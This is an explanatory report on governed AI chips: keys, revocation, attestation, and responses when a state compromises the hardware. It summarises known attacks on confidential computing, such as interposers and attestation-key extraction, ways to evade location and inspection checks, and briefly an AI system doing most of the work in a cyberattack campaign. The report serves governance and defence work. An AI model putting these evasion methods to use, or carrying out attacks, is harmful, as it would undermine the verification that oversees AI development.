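# Revocable credentials and compromise response for governed AI chips

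## Chips, keys and the parties who hold them

Hardware-enabled governance is the use of functions on or beside an AI chip to report what its owner does with it or to restrict what the owner can do with it. These chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) in large data centres, on which companies and states train and run AI models. Governments that want to enforce export controls are interested in this approach, as are people who expect states to sign agreements on AI development and want proof that the other side is complying. A capable state that holds the chips can probably defeat some of the security hardware eventually, so any such scheme needs a plan for responding when that happens. The proposed responses are to revoke a key, stop accepting a compromised chip's reports, let a chip's permission to operate expire, or require it to load repaired firmware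 by a deadline. All of them rely on cryptographic keys, and their success depends a good deal on who holds which key.

Governance proposals focus on AI chips because they are hard to copy and few companies make them. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them need affect few others, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. The report distinguishes mechanisms that give outsiders a view of AI development from mechanisms that enforce a rule. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives examples of both. A chip might report roughly where it is by answering a timed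 signal from a server in a known place, which puts an upper limit on its distance from that server. A chip might enforce a usage limit by requiring a licence, a signed and limited permission, and slowing down or stopping once the licence is used up. Enforcement is meant to prevent an owner from breaking a rule, whereas an owner can still break a rule that the chip only reports on and take the consequences.

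### The three parts of a flexHEG

One of the most detailed proposals is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, set out in three reports from April 2025. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes an AI chip and a second, much smaller "guarantee processor" sealed together in a secure enclosure.

The guarantee processor is a security processor that sits between the AI chip and everything the chip communicates with. It reads the data and instructions going in and out and signs claims about them, for instance that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. Its firmware, the low-level code that runs it, can optionally block workloads that break a rule. The processor's design would be open source so that states that distrust each other could inspect it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in the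 second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, that it need not be powerful and would require roughly enough capacity to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. They also describe a stronger variant, the "interlock", in which all data has to pass through the guarantee processor's part of the circuit to reach the AI chip.

The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. This may be enough against a covert adversary, an owner who cheats only if it expects to stay undetected, provided that inspectors check the enclosure. For an overt adversary, who breaks the rules openly, Petrie and Aarne want a tamper-responsive enclosure. Its sensors detect the intrusion, and a mechanism permanently disables the AI chip before the intruder can get round the rules or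 read out the keys.

### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

These parts rely on public-key signatures to prove anything to an outsider. A signer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature fits the message.

After inspecting a file of training data, an auditor computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the file changes, and signs the hash. When the owner later loads the file, the guarantee processor hashes the data it receives and looks for an auditor's valid signature on the same hash. Petrie and Aarne propose a check of this kind to stop an owner from passing off the output of an earlier, uncounted training run as fresh data. The signature proves only that somebody with the auditor's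 private key signed that hash, not that the auditor read the file carefully or was even the person using the key.

A public key alone does not identify its owner, so it needs a certificate signed by a party whose own key the reader already accepts. The certificate identifies the auditor or chip the key belongs to and specifies what the key may sign and when it expires. The key and its certificate together are a credential. Revocation means declaring a key or a device untrustworthy before its normal expiry.

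Secure boot applies signatures to the code a chip runs. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, gives the steps:

1. The manufacturer generates a key pair.
2. It stores the public key in read-only memory on the device.
3. It signs its firmware with the private key.
4. At each start the device checks the firmware's signature against the stored public key, and does not load code that fails.

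Old firmware still has a valid signature, even if attackers have since found a vulnerability in it, so a signature check alone would let it run. Rollback protection prevents this by having the chip keep a version number in secure memory and run only firmware with a higher number.

Attestation lets someone check a chip's firmware and settings remotely. The chip hashes them and signs the result with its own private key, called the device key. It sends the signed statement to a verifier, who compares it with the list of approved versions. A sound protocol also makes the chip sign a random number that the verifier has just chosen, since otherwise the owner could replay an old answer.

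Ruiloba Portilla points out that attestation depends on a secret stored on the chip, while secure boot does not. For secure boot, the chip has to protect the manufacturer's public key from overwriting and carry out the check correctly, but an attacker who reads all of its memory finds nothing to sign new firmware with. For attestation, anyone who copies the device key can produce statements on an ordinary laptop, and no verifier can distinguish them from the chip's own by the signature. A secure boot failure therefore lets an attacker run the wrong code on a chip they hold, while a leaked device key lets them deceive remote verifiers about a chip that may be running anything. This is why the enclosure in the flexHEG design wipes the device key as soon as it detects tampering.

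### What exists today

Secure boot and attestation are ordinary commercial technology. According to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features that governance would need. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some firms sell hardware with licences that switch certain features on or off.

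Manufacturers did not build these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Nvidia's Confidential Computing, for example, isolates a workload on the GPU and lets the GPU attest to its state, but when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that it would resist sophisticated physical tampering. It was then an early-access product that covered a single server node. CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the gaps, mainly in physical security, with 18 months to four years of work.

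The rest of the flexHEG design is still a proposal: a dedicated guarantee processor, a secure enclosure around an AI chip, a regulator's licence that the chip needs to run, and updates that several states must sign. High-grade enclosures exist for small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products from IBM and a firm called Private Machines with the top rating under the American FIPS-140 standard. An AI chip is harder to seal because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out.

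More recent surveys describe much the same situation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement and rates the feasibility of each. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which also proposes its own enforcement design, reports that enforcement mechanisms in particular remain mostly policy proposals rather than circuits an engineer could build.

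Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts. Firmware changes would come sooner but would have to rely on the chips' existing physical security. In the meantime, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running with few or no guarantees.

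Legislation has focused on chip location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" against smuggling. The March 2026 committee text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and would accept periodic on-site audits as one way to meet it. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In mid-November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual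 defence act. This debate does not apply to enclosures or to updates signed by several states, which are much further off.

### Who holds which key

On an ordinary chip today the manufacturer signs the firmware, and that is nearly the whole story. A governed chip brings in more parties.

| Key | Who holds the private half | What it signs | Who or what checks the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | One chip; the owner has the chip but should never see the key | Attestations | The verifier |
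| Auditor's key | The auditor | Statements about data, workloads or inspections | The verifier or the guarantee processor |
| Licence-signing key | The regulator | Licences | The chip |
| Update-signing keys | The approvers, one key each | Firmware updates | The chip |

In the third flexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the approvers to be major states or groups of states. The factory would write the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor at assembly. In the basic version, a chip would accept an update only if every approver had signed it.

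The technical report describes a more general rule, "k of n". The chip hashes the new firmware and checks the signatures that came with it. It ignores signatures from unknown signers and repeat signatures from the same signer, and it accepts the update once it has counted k valid ones. An accepted update can change k or the list of signers.

The last column of the table matters for revocation. A verifier who no longer trusts a device key can remove it from a list kept in an office. But the public keys that chips use to check licences and updates are stored inside the chips, in the owner's buildings, so changing what a chip accepts requires getting a message to it that it will act on.

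From here on, this report uses an invented example to show who might hold these keys. State B owns 100,000 AI chips in data centres on its own territory, about as many as in one large training cluster; O'Gara and colleagues put the clusters of frontier developers at more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Under an agreement between the two states, State A is the verifier and receives the chips' attestations. Auditors whom both states accept sign statements about training data and inspections, and a regulator set up for the purpose signs licences. Five approvers hold update-signing keys: State A, State B and three other governments. As the chips' owner, State B has the most to gain from cheating, but its signature may also be needed to repair them.

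### A test for compensating controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *compensating controls* in its glossary as controls that an organisation uses in place of baseline controls and that provide "equivalent or comparable protection". In this report, a compensating control is, more loosely, any safeguard that limits the harm when another safeguard is missing or has failed. Revoking a stolen key, for example, is worth doing even if everyone is still worse off than before the theft.

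The card-payment industry's rulebook, PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), has stricter criteria. For example, a company must encrypt administrators' passwords when it sends them over a network. If it cannot, it may not count long, complex passwords and a lockout after wrong guesses as compensation, because neither stops an eavesdropper from reading the password in transit. But if a company has a vulnerable network service that the vendor has not yet patched, it may compensate by isolating the service, restricting which devices can reach it and monitoring the traffic. These measures are separate from the service, so they keep working while it remains vulnerable.

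By the same reasoning, any response to a compromised chip or key must still work after the protection it compensates for has failed. Suppose State B has extracted the device keys of 500 of its chips. If State A demands that every chip attest to running new, repaired firmware, State B can use the extracted keys to sign that attestation for those 500, whether or not they run the firmware. Removing the 500 keys from State A's list of acceptable chips would still work, because it relies only on State A's own records, but State A must first learn which 500 chips are compromised.

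Under the payment standard, a compensating control cannot make up for a requirement missed in the past, and the same limit applies to AI chips. If State B trained a forbidden model on those chips last spring, revoking their keys in the autumn does not remove the model.

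## How a state could defeat the hardware

State B keeps its 100,000 chips in its own buildings, behind its own guards, for as long as it likes. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has usually aimed to protect a user's secrets from outsiders, whereas a governed chip has to stay secure against its own user. This is the main reason the people proposing this hardware expect some of it to fail.

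Because State B has the chips in its possession, it can study one design for years. It has thousands of identical chips to practise on, so it can ruin some while it learns and tell inspectors that they were faulty or lost. It can also equip a good laboratory. Scanning electron microscopes, which image a chip's circuits, are getting cheaper, and so are focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip. Manufacturers inspect and alter chips to find out why some fail, and an attacker can use the same methods. O'Gara and colleagues describe one trend that helps the defence. Circuits are shrinking and chips have more layers of wiring, which makes a particular security feature harder to find. The same complexity also makes it harder for an inspector to find a deliberately planted flaw.

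State B may even have helped to make the chips. A state that has to accept a security processor in its data centres will want to help design or manufacture it, to be sure that it contains no backdoor. Petrie and Aarne warn that this would also let the state plant a weakness, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. They suggest comparing the open-source design with scans of randomly chosen chips, or installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's answer. They still consider such subtle weaknesses very hard to rule out.

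Some attacks leave the chip's security intact. State B could steal the keys that authorise chips, disguise a forbidden workload so that the guarantee processor misclassifies it, or secretly link two clusters that are supposed to be separate.

### Attackers by resources and by openness

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers into three tiers. Tier 1 consists of companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They would mostly look for logical weaknesses, such as a poorly enforced secure boot or a bug in the code that validates licences, and existing techniques can in principle stop them. Tier 2 consists of well-funded groups outside government, working from countries that tolerate them. They could use commercially available tools to work out a key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or to disturb its voltage while it checks a licence, but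 only on selected chips. Tier 3 consists of states with specialised semiconductor laboratories, including State B. They can open a chip, probe its wiring, edit its circuits or reverse-engineer the entire design.

The paper argues that these laboratory attacks do not scale, because even a very capable state could not plausibly edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. It describes a greater concern about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would be present in a whole production run. In this report's terms, the laboratory attack is a single-chip break, which the attacker must repeat on every chip, and the backdoor is a class break, one flaw that defeats every chip of a design or firmware version.

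The scaling argument depends heavily on how long each chip takes to alter. If one chip took a technician a full day, 400 technicians each working 250 days a year could alter State B's 100,000 chips in a year. That is a big programme, but leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so the wages would be small compared with the value of the hardware. Petrie and Aarne expect a state in open breach to set up a systematic process if it finds a physical weakness. They say its feasibility would depend on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. There is some precedent for industrial rework of AI hardware. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in data centres.

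State B's options also depend on whether it is hiding. As a covert adversary, it has to keep the project secret and work only on chips whose absence or alteration it can explain. A company in that position could probably trust only a few employees, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's deception over emissions tests. Petrie and Aarne think a state could involve hundreds of specialists and still hope to stay hidden, and that its main constraints would be random inspections and foreign intelligence services. As an overt adversary, State B could put thousands of experts to work on every chip it has.

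The number of chips a state must compromise also depends on its goal. One may be enough to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but training a large model without a licence takes thousands.

Petrie and Aarne want most states to lose more than they gain by cheating, which does not require perfect security. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty under which inspections made secret violations harder. The precedent is awkward because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of that treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a similar standard, modelled on nuclear inspections, under which a state's attack on its own chips should leave evidence that someone can find later. Such evidence, like a tamper-evident enclosure, would be of little use to State A once State B had openly left the agreement.

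### What sealed enclosures have withstood

Defense against an overt adversary depends a good deal on the tamper-responsive enclosure. A typical design has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Circuits inside measure the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. Cutting through the wall changes the readings, and other sensors detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes. When it detects tampering, an ordinary security module erases its keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to disable the AI chip as well, such as a capacitor that discharges a destructive voltage into it.

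Nobody has publicly broken the enclosure of any of the four products with the top FIPS-140 rating. Researchers once extracted a key from an older IBM device, the 4758, but they did it through the device's command software, without breaching the enclosure. This record is limited evidence of security, because manufacturers publish too little about their protections for outsiders to judge them easily, and a state that had found a way in would have good reason to keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably compromise even the best current enclosures. They could not estimate the cost per device, which determines whether State B could free a handful of chips or all of them.

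The record also does not carry over neatly to AI chips, because the certified products are small and run cool, and their buyers generally want to keep intruders out. A larger enclosure around a whole tray or rack of AI chips would be quicker to design, but one successful breach would then expose every chip inside.

False alarms are also a problem. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its chip once in a thousand years, State B would still lose about 100 chips a year and could fairly complain. This will put designers under pressure to make the sensors less sensitive.

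Tamper-evident seals are simpler and have a worse reputation. Petrie and Aarne say that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War designs, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips undetected, especially where inspectors also have cameras.

### Attacks on confidential computing

The public evidence about attestation without an enclosure is much better. It comes from confidential computing, a feature of server processors that isolates a customer's program from whoever runs the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs an attestation of what it has loaded. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection from the CPU to the GPU.

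In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on these systems: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small piece of hardware that sits between the processor and its memory. The first two work on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM gives an attacker access to protected memory. It also evades the checks that a processor makes at start-up, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes. WireTap yields a key with which the attacker can forge SGX attestations. The WireTap attack took under 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an online post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

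*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to current servers with DDR5 memory. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for such a set-up. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's verification service rated as fully up to date. With these keys, they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked for software running without protection. One forged report passed at the highest level of trust even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

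Estimates of how long TEE.fail takes range from three minutes, in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in the Ritual engineer's post. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, which an owner already has. The attack breaks only one chip at a time, but repeating it would hardly slow a state down. At 15 minutes a machine, fifty attack kits working round the clock could get through 100,000 machines in about three weeks.

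#### The effect on Nvidia's attestation

Chuang and colleagues defeated Nvidia's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. In the deployments they attacked, a remote user relied on one report about the CPU and another about the GPU. The researchers forged the CPU report and used a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as the GPU report. Their workloads then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection.

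A valid signature from a GPU may show State A only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere. With a register of all 100,000 chips, State B would have to produce a report from each one and could not use one chip to stand in for many, but State A could still be wrong about what the chips were doing.

Nvidia's system now also covers servers with several GPUs and encrypts the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). On the Intel-based systems in that paper, a verifier still checks a TDX report together with the GPU's own, so a stolen Intel key could still undermine the result. Researchers who build on these features often do not address physical attacks. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to properties of large AI models, excludes interposers and the physical swapping of GPUs from the attacks it is meant to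 resist.

TEE.fail is limited as evidence about AI chips because their high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no socket where an attacker could plug in an interposer. A flexHEG would also enclose the whole assembly. The attack is strong evidence about the attestation people could use today, but weaker evidence about hardware that nobody has built yet.

#### What the vendors answered

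Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD took the same view and planned no firmware updates. This position is defensible for their usual customers, who rely on a cloud company's guards and locked doors to keep attackers away from the machines.

Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix current processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside a CPU, so the flaw will last as long as the processors do. The flaw is in the memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Intel had used a stronger method on earlier client processors but gave it up to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

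In the meantime, users can check that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or accept only particular processors they know are in one. Neither remedy works for State A, because the data centres belong to State B.

#### An update that does not restore trust

The most relevant result for governed chips, from May 2026, concerns the link between firmware updates and device keys. AMD's SEV-SNP gives each chip a different signing key for every firmware version. The chip hashes a secret root seed repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. In simplified form, version *v* receives the seed after 255 − *v* rounds, so version 10 receives it after 245 rounds and version 11 after 244. Anyone with version 11's value can hash it once to get version 10's, but nobody can run the hash backwards. An attacker who breaks version 10 should therefore be unable to sign as version 11, and installing version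 11 should make the chip trustworthy again.

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with this feature. They could then compute the key for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released, so a verifier who insisted on the latest firmware would still have accepted their forgeries. Earlier researchers had extracted the seed by physically disturbing the processor's voltage, but Shen and Qin used only software. Each chip has its own seed, so an attacker has to repeat the extraction for every chip, but can do so without opening the case.

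Shen and Qin started from a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in a 2021 bulletin without giving technical details. More than four years later, they were the first to show publicly how to exploit it. After they reported the exploit in January 2026, AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May and then published a security notice. Most of the repairs they propose would change the hardware or the start-up code permanently written into the chip at the factory, so they could protect future processors but would do little for those already in use.

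Researchers are also finding ways to attack GPUs. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes attacks that disturb the memory of an Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer card, and give the attacker full control of the host computer. Such attacks are a serious problem for a company that rents out its GPUs, but State B would gain less from them because it already controls its host computers.

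### Faster discovery and slow replacement

AI is likely to shorten the search for such flaws, although the evidence on hardware is still indirect. O'Gara and colleagues note that attackers already use machine learning to extract secrets from a chip's physical emissions, and that it has beaten established defences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work on the secure enclaves of small microcontrollers, in which automated tools rediscovered flaws that people had found only by manual analysis. Those tools used symbolic analysis, which systematically explores what a program can do, so they show what automation can achieve rather than what current AI models can.

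AI models can do much of the work of an attack on ordinary computer systems. According to Anthropic's analysis of one campaign, reported by VentureBeat, an AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only at critical points. Shen and Qin read old security bulletins and reverse-engineered firmware to work out what the flaws were, and an AI agent could plausibly do much of that. It would help less with cutting open an enclosure, which still requires a laboratory and a supply of chips. AI may therefore make class breaks in firmware more common without making single-chip physical attacks much cheaper.

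Defenders can use the same tools, and an open-source guarantee processor would let them search its code for flaws before any chip leaves the factory. Their position is weaker after that, because State B needs to find only one flaw that the designers missed and can keep looking for as long as the chips remain useful.

If the flaw is in silicon, replacing the affected chips could take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace old chips at the frontier. That includes the time to change the designs, which is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. It also includes the time for old chips to lose their usefulness, which is based on data on installed Nvidia chips from Epoch AI, a research institute. Total installed computing power was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips in service when a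 new generation launches would make up about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9, even if nobody retired any.

These figures depend on how fast computing power grows. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, the old chips would take about 5.5 to 8 years to shrink to the same shares. On the other hand, repairing one known flaw should take less time than designing a new enclosure. The estimate also describes the world's total stock of chips. If State B cannot buy the new generation, it will keep its 100,000 old ones.

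O'Gara and colleagues see an advantage in rapid chip turnover. If chips last around three years and each generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to start again with each generation. This works against a state that must keep buying new chips to stay at the frontier. It helps less if a few thousand old chips are enough to do what the agreement forbids.

### What each kind of failure leaves working

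The table applies the test for compensating controls to five kinds of failure.

| Failure | What still works | Responses that can help | Responses that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key extracted | The chip's own licence and update checks, unless the owner has attacked those too; other chips' attestations | Removing the key from the verifier's list | Asking the chip to attest to repaired firmware, because the owner can sign that claim |
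| Enforcement logic bypassed on one chip | Other chips; the verifier's list; physical inspection | Withdrawing trust from the chip; removing it from the data centre | Licence lapse; firmware update |
| Class break in firmware | Secure boot and device keys, if the flaw does not reach them | An update with a deadline, on chips the owner has not yet altered; refusing attestations from the old version | An update on chips the owner has already altered; revoking a few device keys while the flaw remains on the rest |
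| Class break in silicon | Safeguards outside the chip, such as inspections and separate power meters | Withdrawing trust from the whole model; replacing the chips | A firmware update, unless it can work around the flawed circuit; licence lapse, if the flaw lets the owner bypass the licence check |
| Auditor's, regulator's or approver's key stolen | The chips themselves; the other signers' keys | Revoking and replacing the key, which requires an update if chips store its public half | Revoking device keys; licence lapse, if the thief can sign licences |

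These categories can overlap. A firmware flaw may also expose the device key, as one did on AMD's Milan processors. The verifier then cannot rely on an attestation that the owner has installed the patch.

For enforcement, the second row is the most important. Letting a licence lapse and ordering an update both depend on a check inside the chip, so they are not independent safeguards. Suppose State B has altered 500 chips so that the licence check always succeeds. If the regulator stops signing licences, those chips keep running. If the approvers then sign repaired firmware, State B does not install it on those chips, and the deadline has no effect because it relies on the same check. State A can still refuse to accept the chips' attestations. That would hurt a state that wants others to believe it is complying, but it would not stop an overt adversary from using the chips.

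Both responses are still useful on chips that State B has not yet altered. If it has used a firmware flaw to alter 5,000 chips, the other 95,000 will still stop when their licences run out or the deadline passes. Each week of delay gives State B time to alter more of them.

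## Finding out that a chip or key has been compromised

State A cannot revoke a key or withdraw trust from a chip until it at least suspects that something is wrong. It has several possible sources of evidence, but each misses some kinds of compromise.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seals, enclosures and inspections | Physical tampering; missing or swapped chips | Attacks through software; flaws planted at the factory |
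| One device identity in two places | A copied device key | A copy that answers only while the real chip stays silent |
| Power and network measurements | Undeclared work, however the owner got round the chip's security | Undeclared work too small to stand out |
| Public signing logs | Misuse of an auditor's, regulator's or approver's key | Signatures that never reach the log |
| Independent security research | Class breaks in firmware or silicon | Whether the owner has used them |
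| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Potentially anything, including stolen keys and planted flaws | Projects with few and loyal participants |

### Evidence from chips and keys

A tamper-evident seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a faster signal, in which every chip regularly sends an "all OK" message and inspectors investigate any chip that misses one. They also describe deriving the device key from the electrical properties of the enclosure's walls. Cutting a wall changes those properties, so the chip can no longer derive its key and its attestations stop. Neither method would catch a software attack like Shen and Qin's, which leaves the enclosure intact and would let the attacker sign the "all OK" messages.

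State A may notice a copied device key if the copy and the real chip both answer its challenges, especially from two places at once. State B can avoid this by moving the real chip to a secret data centre and leaving an ordinary computer with the copied key to answer in its place. State A then sees one identity, in the expected location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation covers a GPU's identity and firmware but not its location. A location check that relies on the device key will find the ordinary computer instead of the chip.

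In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying a GPU by its physical quirks instead of its key. Their program makes the GPU's processing blocks race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the blocks reach the counter varies between GPUs, so it can serve as a fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many random starting numbers before selling the chip, and State A would later ask for the fingerprint for one it had not used before. In a test of 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and using the better match of two runs identified it every time.

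That result is promising, but the test was very small. Tee and Happel have not shown that the method can distinguish 100,000 chips, or that a fingerprint survives transport and temperature changes. Timing is also a weakness. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so if State B could finish 1% sooner, it would gain 29 milliseconds. In that time, a signal at the speed of light could travel to a site 4,350 kilometres away and back.

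Key-based location checks look like good value against ordinary smugglers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. This result seems unlikely to hold against State B, whose laboratory can extract keys.

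The theft of a signing key leaves no mark on any chip, so State A needs another way to detect the theft. It could reject any auditor's statement that does not appear in a public log, and each auditor could then search the log for signatures it never made. The web's certificate system uses logs of this kind. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash represents the whole list. Removing an entry changes that final hash, which makes the deletion obvious.

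Logs would do less to protect licences. Somebody who stole the regulator's key could send licences directly to State B's chips without logging them, unless the chips also required a signed receipt from the log. A bribed auditor's statements would look normal too, although they would stay on record for anyone who later checked the data.

### Evidence from outside the chips

If State B has broken the chips' security, their attestations may be consistent with each other and still false. Separate instruments could contradict them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper whose lead author is at the research organisation RAND, describe three signs of undeclared work that power meters and similar sensors could pick up:

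- the declared work runs more slowly than it should;
- the chips draw more power than that work needs;
- the detailed pattern of the measurements does not fit it.

Devices that copy network traffic could provide a further check. They do not rely on the chip's security, so they could expose the use of a class break that nobody outside State B has identified.

They are imprecise, however. Baker and colleagues think they suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared computing. If State A could account for State B's power use only to within 5%, the work of about 5,000 chips could go undetected within that margin.

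People working on a secret programme may also reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and 1,254 to Google's Gemini paper, and breaking the hardware would involve more people. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told them that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the company's software enforces several approvals. They suggest regular private meetings between State B's employees and State A's representatives, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. State B could respond by using a small, closely watched team, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

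Intelligence agencies do not need State B's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. To enforce export controls on AI chips, American authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments, sometimes inside the servers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Crouse (2025) in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, has mapped routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China, including purchases by universities. These methods still seem to miss a lot of smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, whereas indictments and journalists have exposed little more than ten schemes.

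Outside researchers may find a class break before State A has any sign that State B is using it. Aarne and Petrie propose giving them randomly chosen devices to attack. But hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues that manufacturers rarely ask leading laboratories to test their products, and Nvidia said at the time that it had no bug bounty programme.

### How many chips to inspect

Aarne and Petrie want a register of all governed chips. Inspectors would choose chips from it at random and check that the registered owner still has each one and that nobody has tampered with it. The number of chips they need to inspect depends on the share that State B has altered.

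Call that share *f*. A chip chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* independent choices are all clean with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of choosing at least one altered chip is therefore:

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Solving for *n* gives *n* = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up. For a 95% chance of detection among State B's 100,000 chips, the results are:

| Altered chips | Share of the total | Inspections needed |
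|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the total number of chips. If 1% of a million chips were altered, 299 random inspections would still give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors therefore need to check relatively few chips to have a good chance of catching a state that has altered the thousands it needs for a large training run. Random inspection is nearly useless against a state that has opened one chip to steal a model's weights, since inspectors would have to examine 95,000 of the 100,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it.

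The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they miss half of them, they need 598 visits instead of 299 to catch tampering with 1% of the chips. If State B used a software attack that left no physical trace, inspectors would not find it however many visits they made.

Inspections must also give State B no time to prepare. Rehman objects to the Chip Security Act describing audits as "periodic", because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence first. Remote video would cost less than a visit, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an owner could stage the scene or use AI to fake it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips record when they lose power, so that inspectors can ask about unexplained gaps. These records would also help inspectors choose suspicious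 chips to check, in addition to random ones.

### The missing chips problem

Suppose State B alters 1,000 chips, moves them to a secret site and reports that they failed and were scrapped. The inspectors strike them off the register and sample from the remaining 99,000. Those are all clean, so the inspectors would find no altered chips even if they examined every one on the list.

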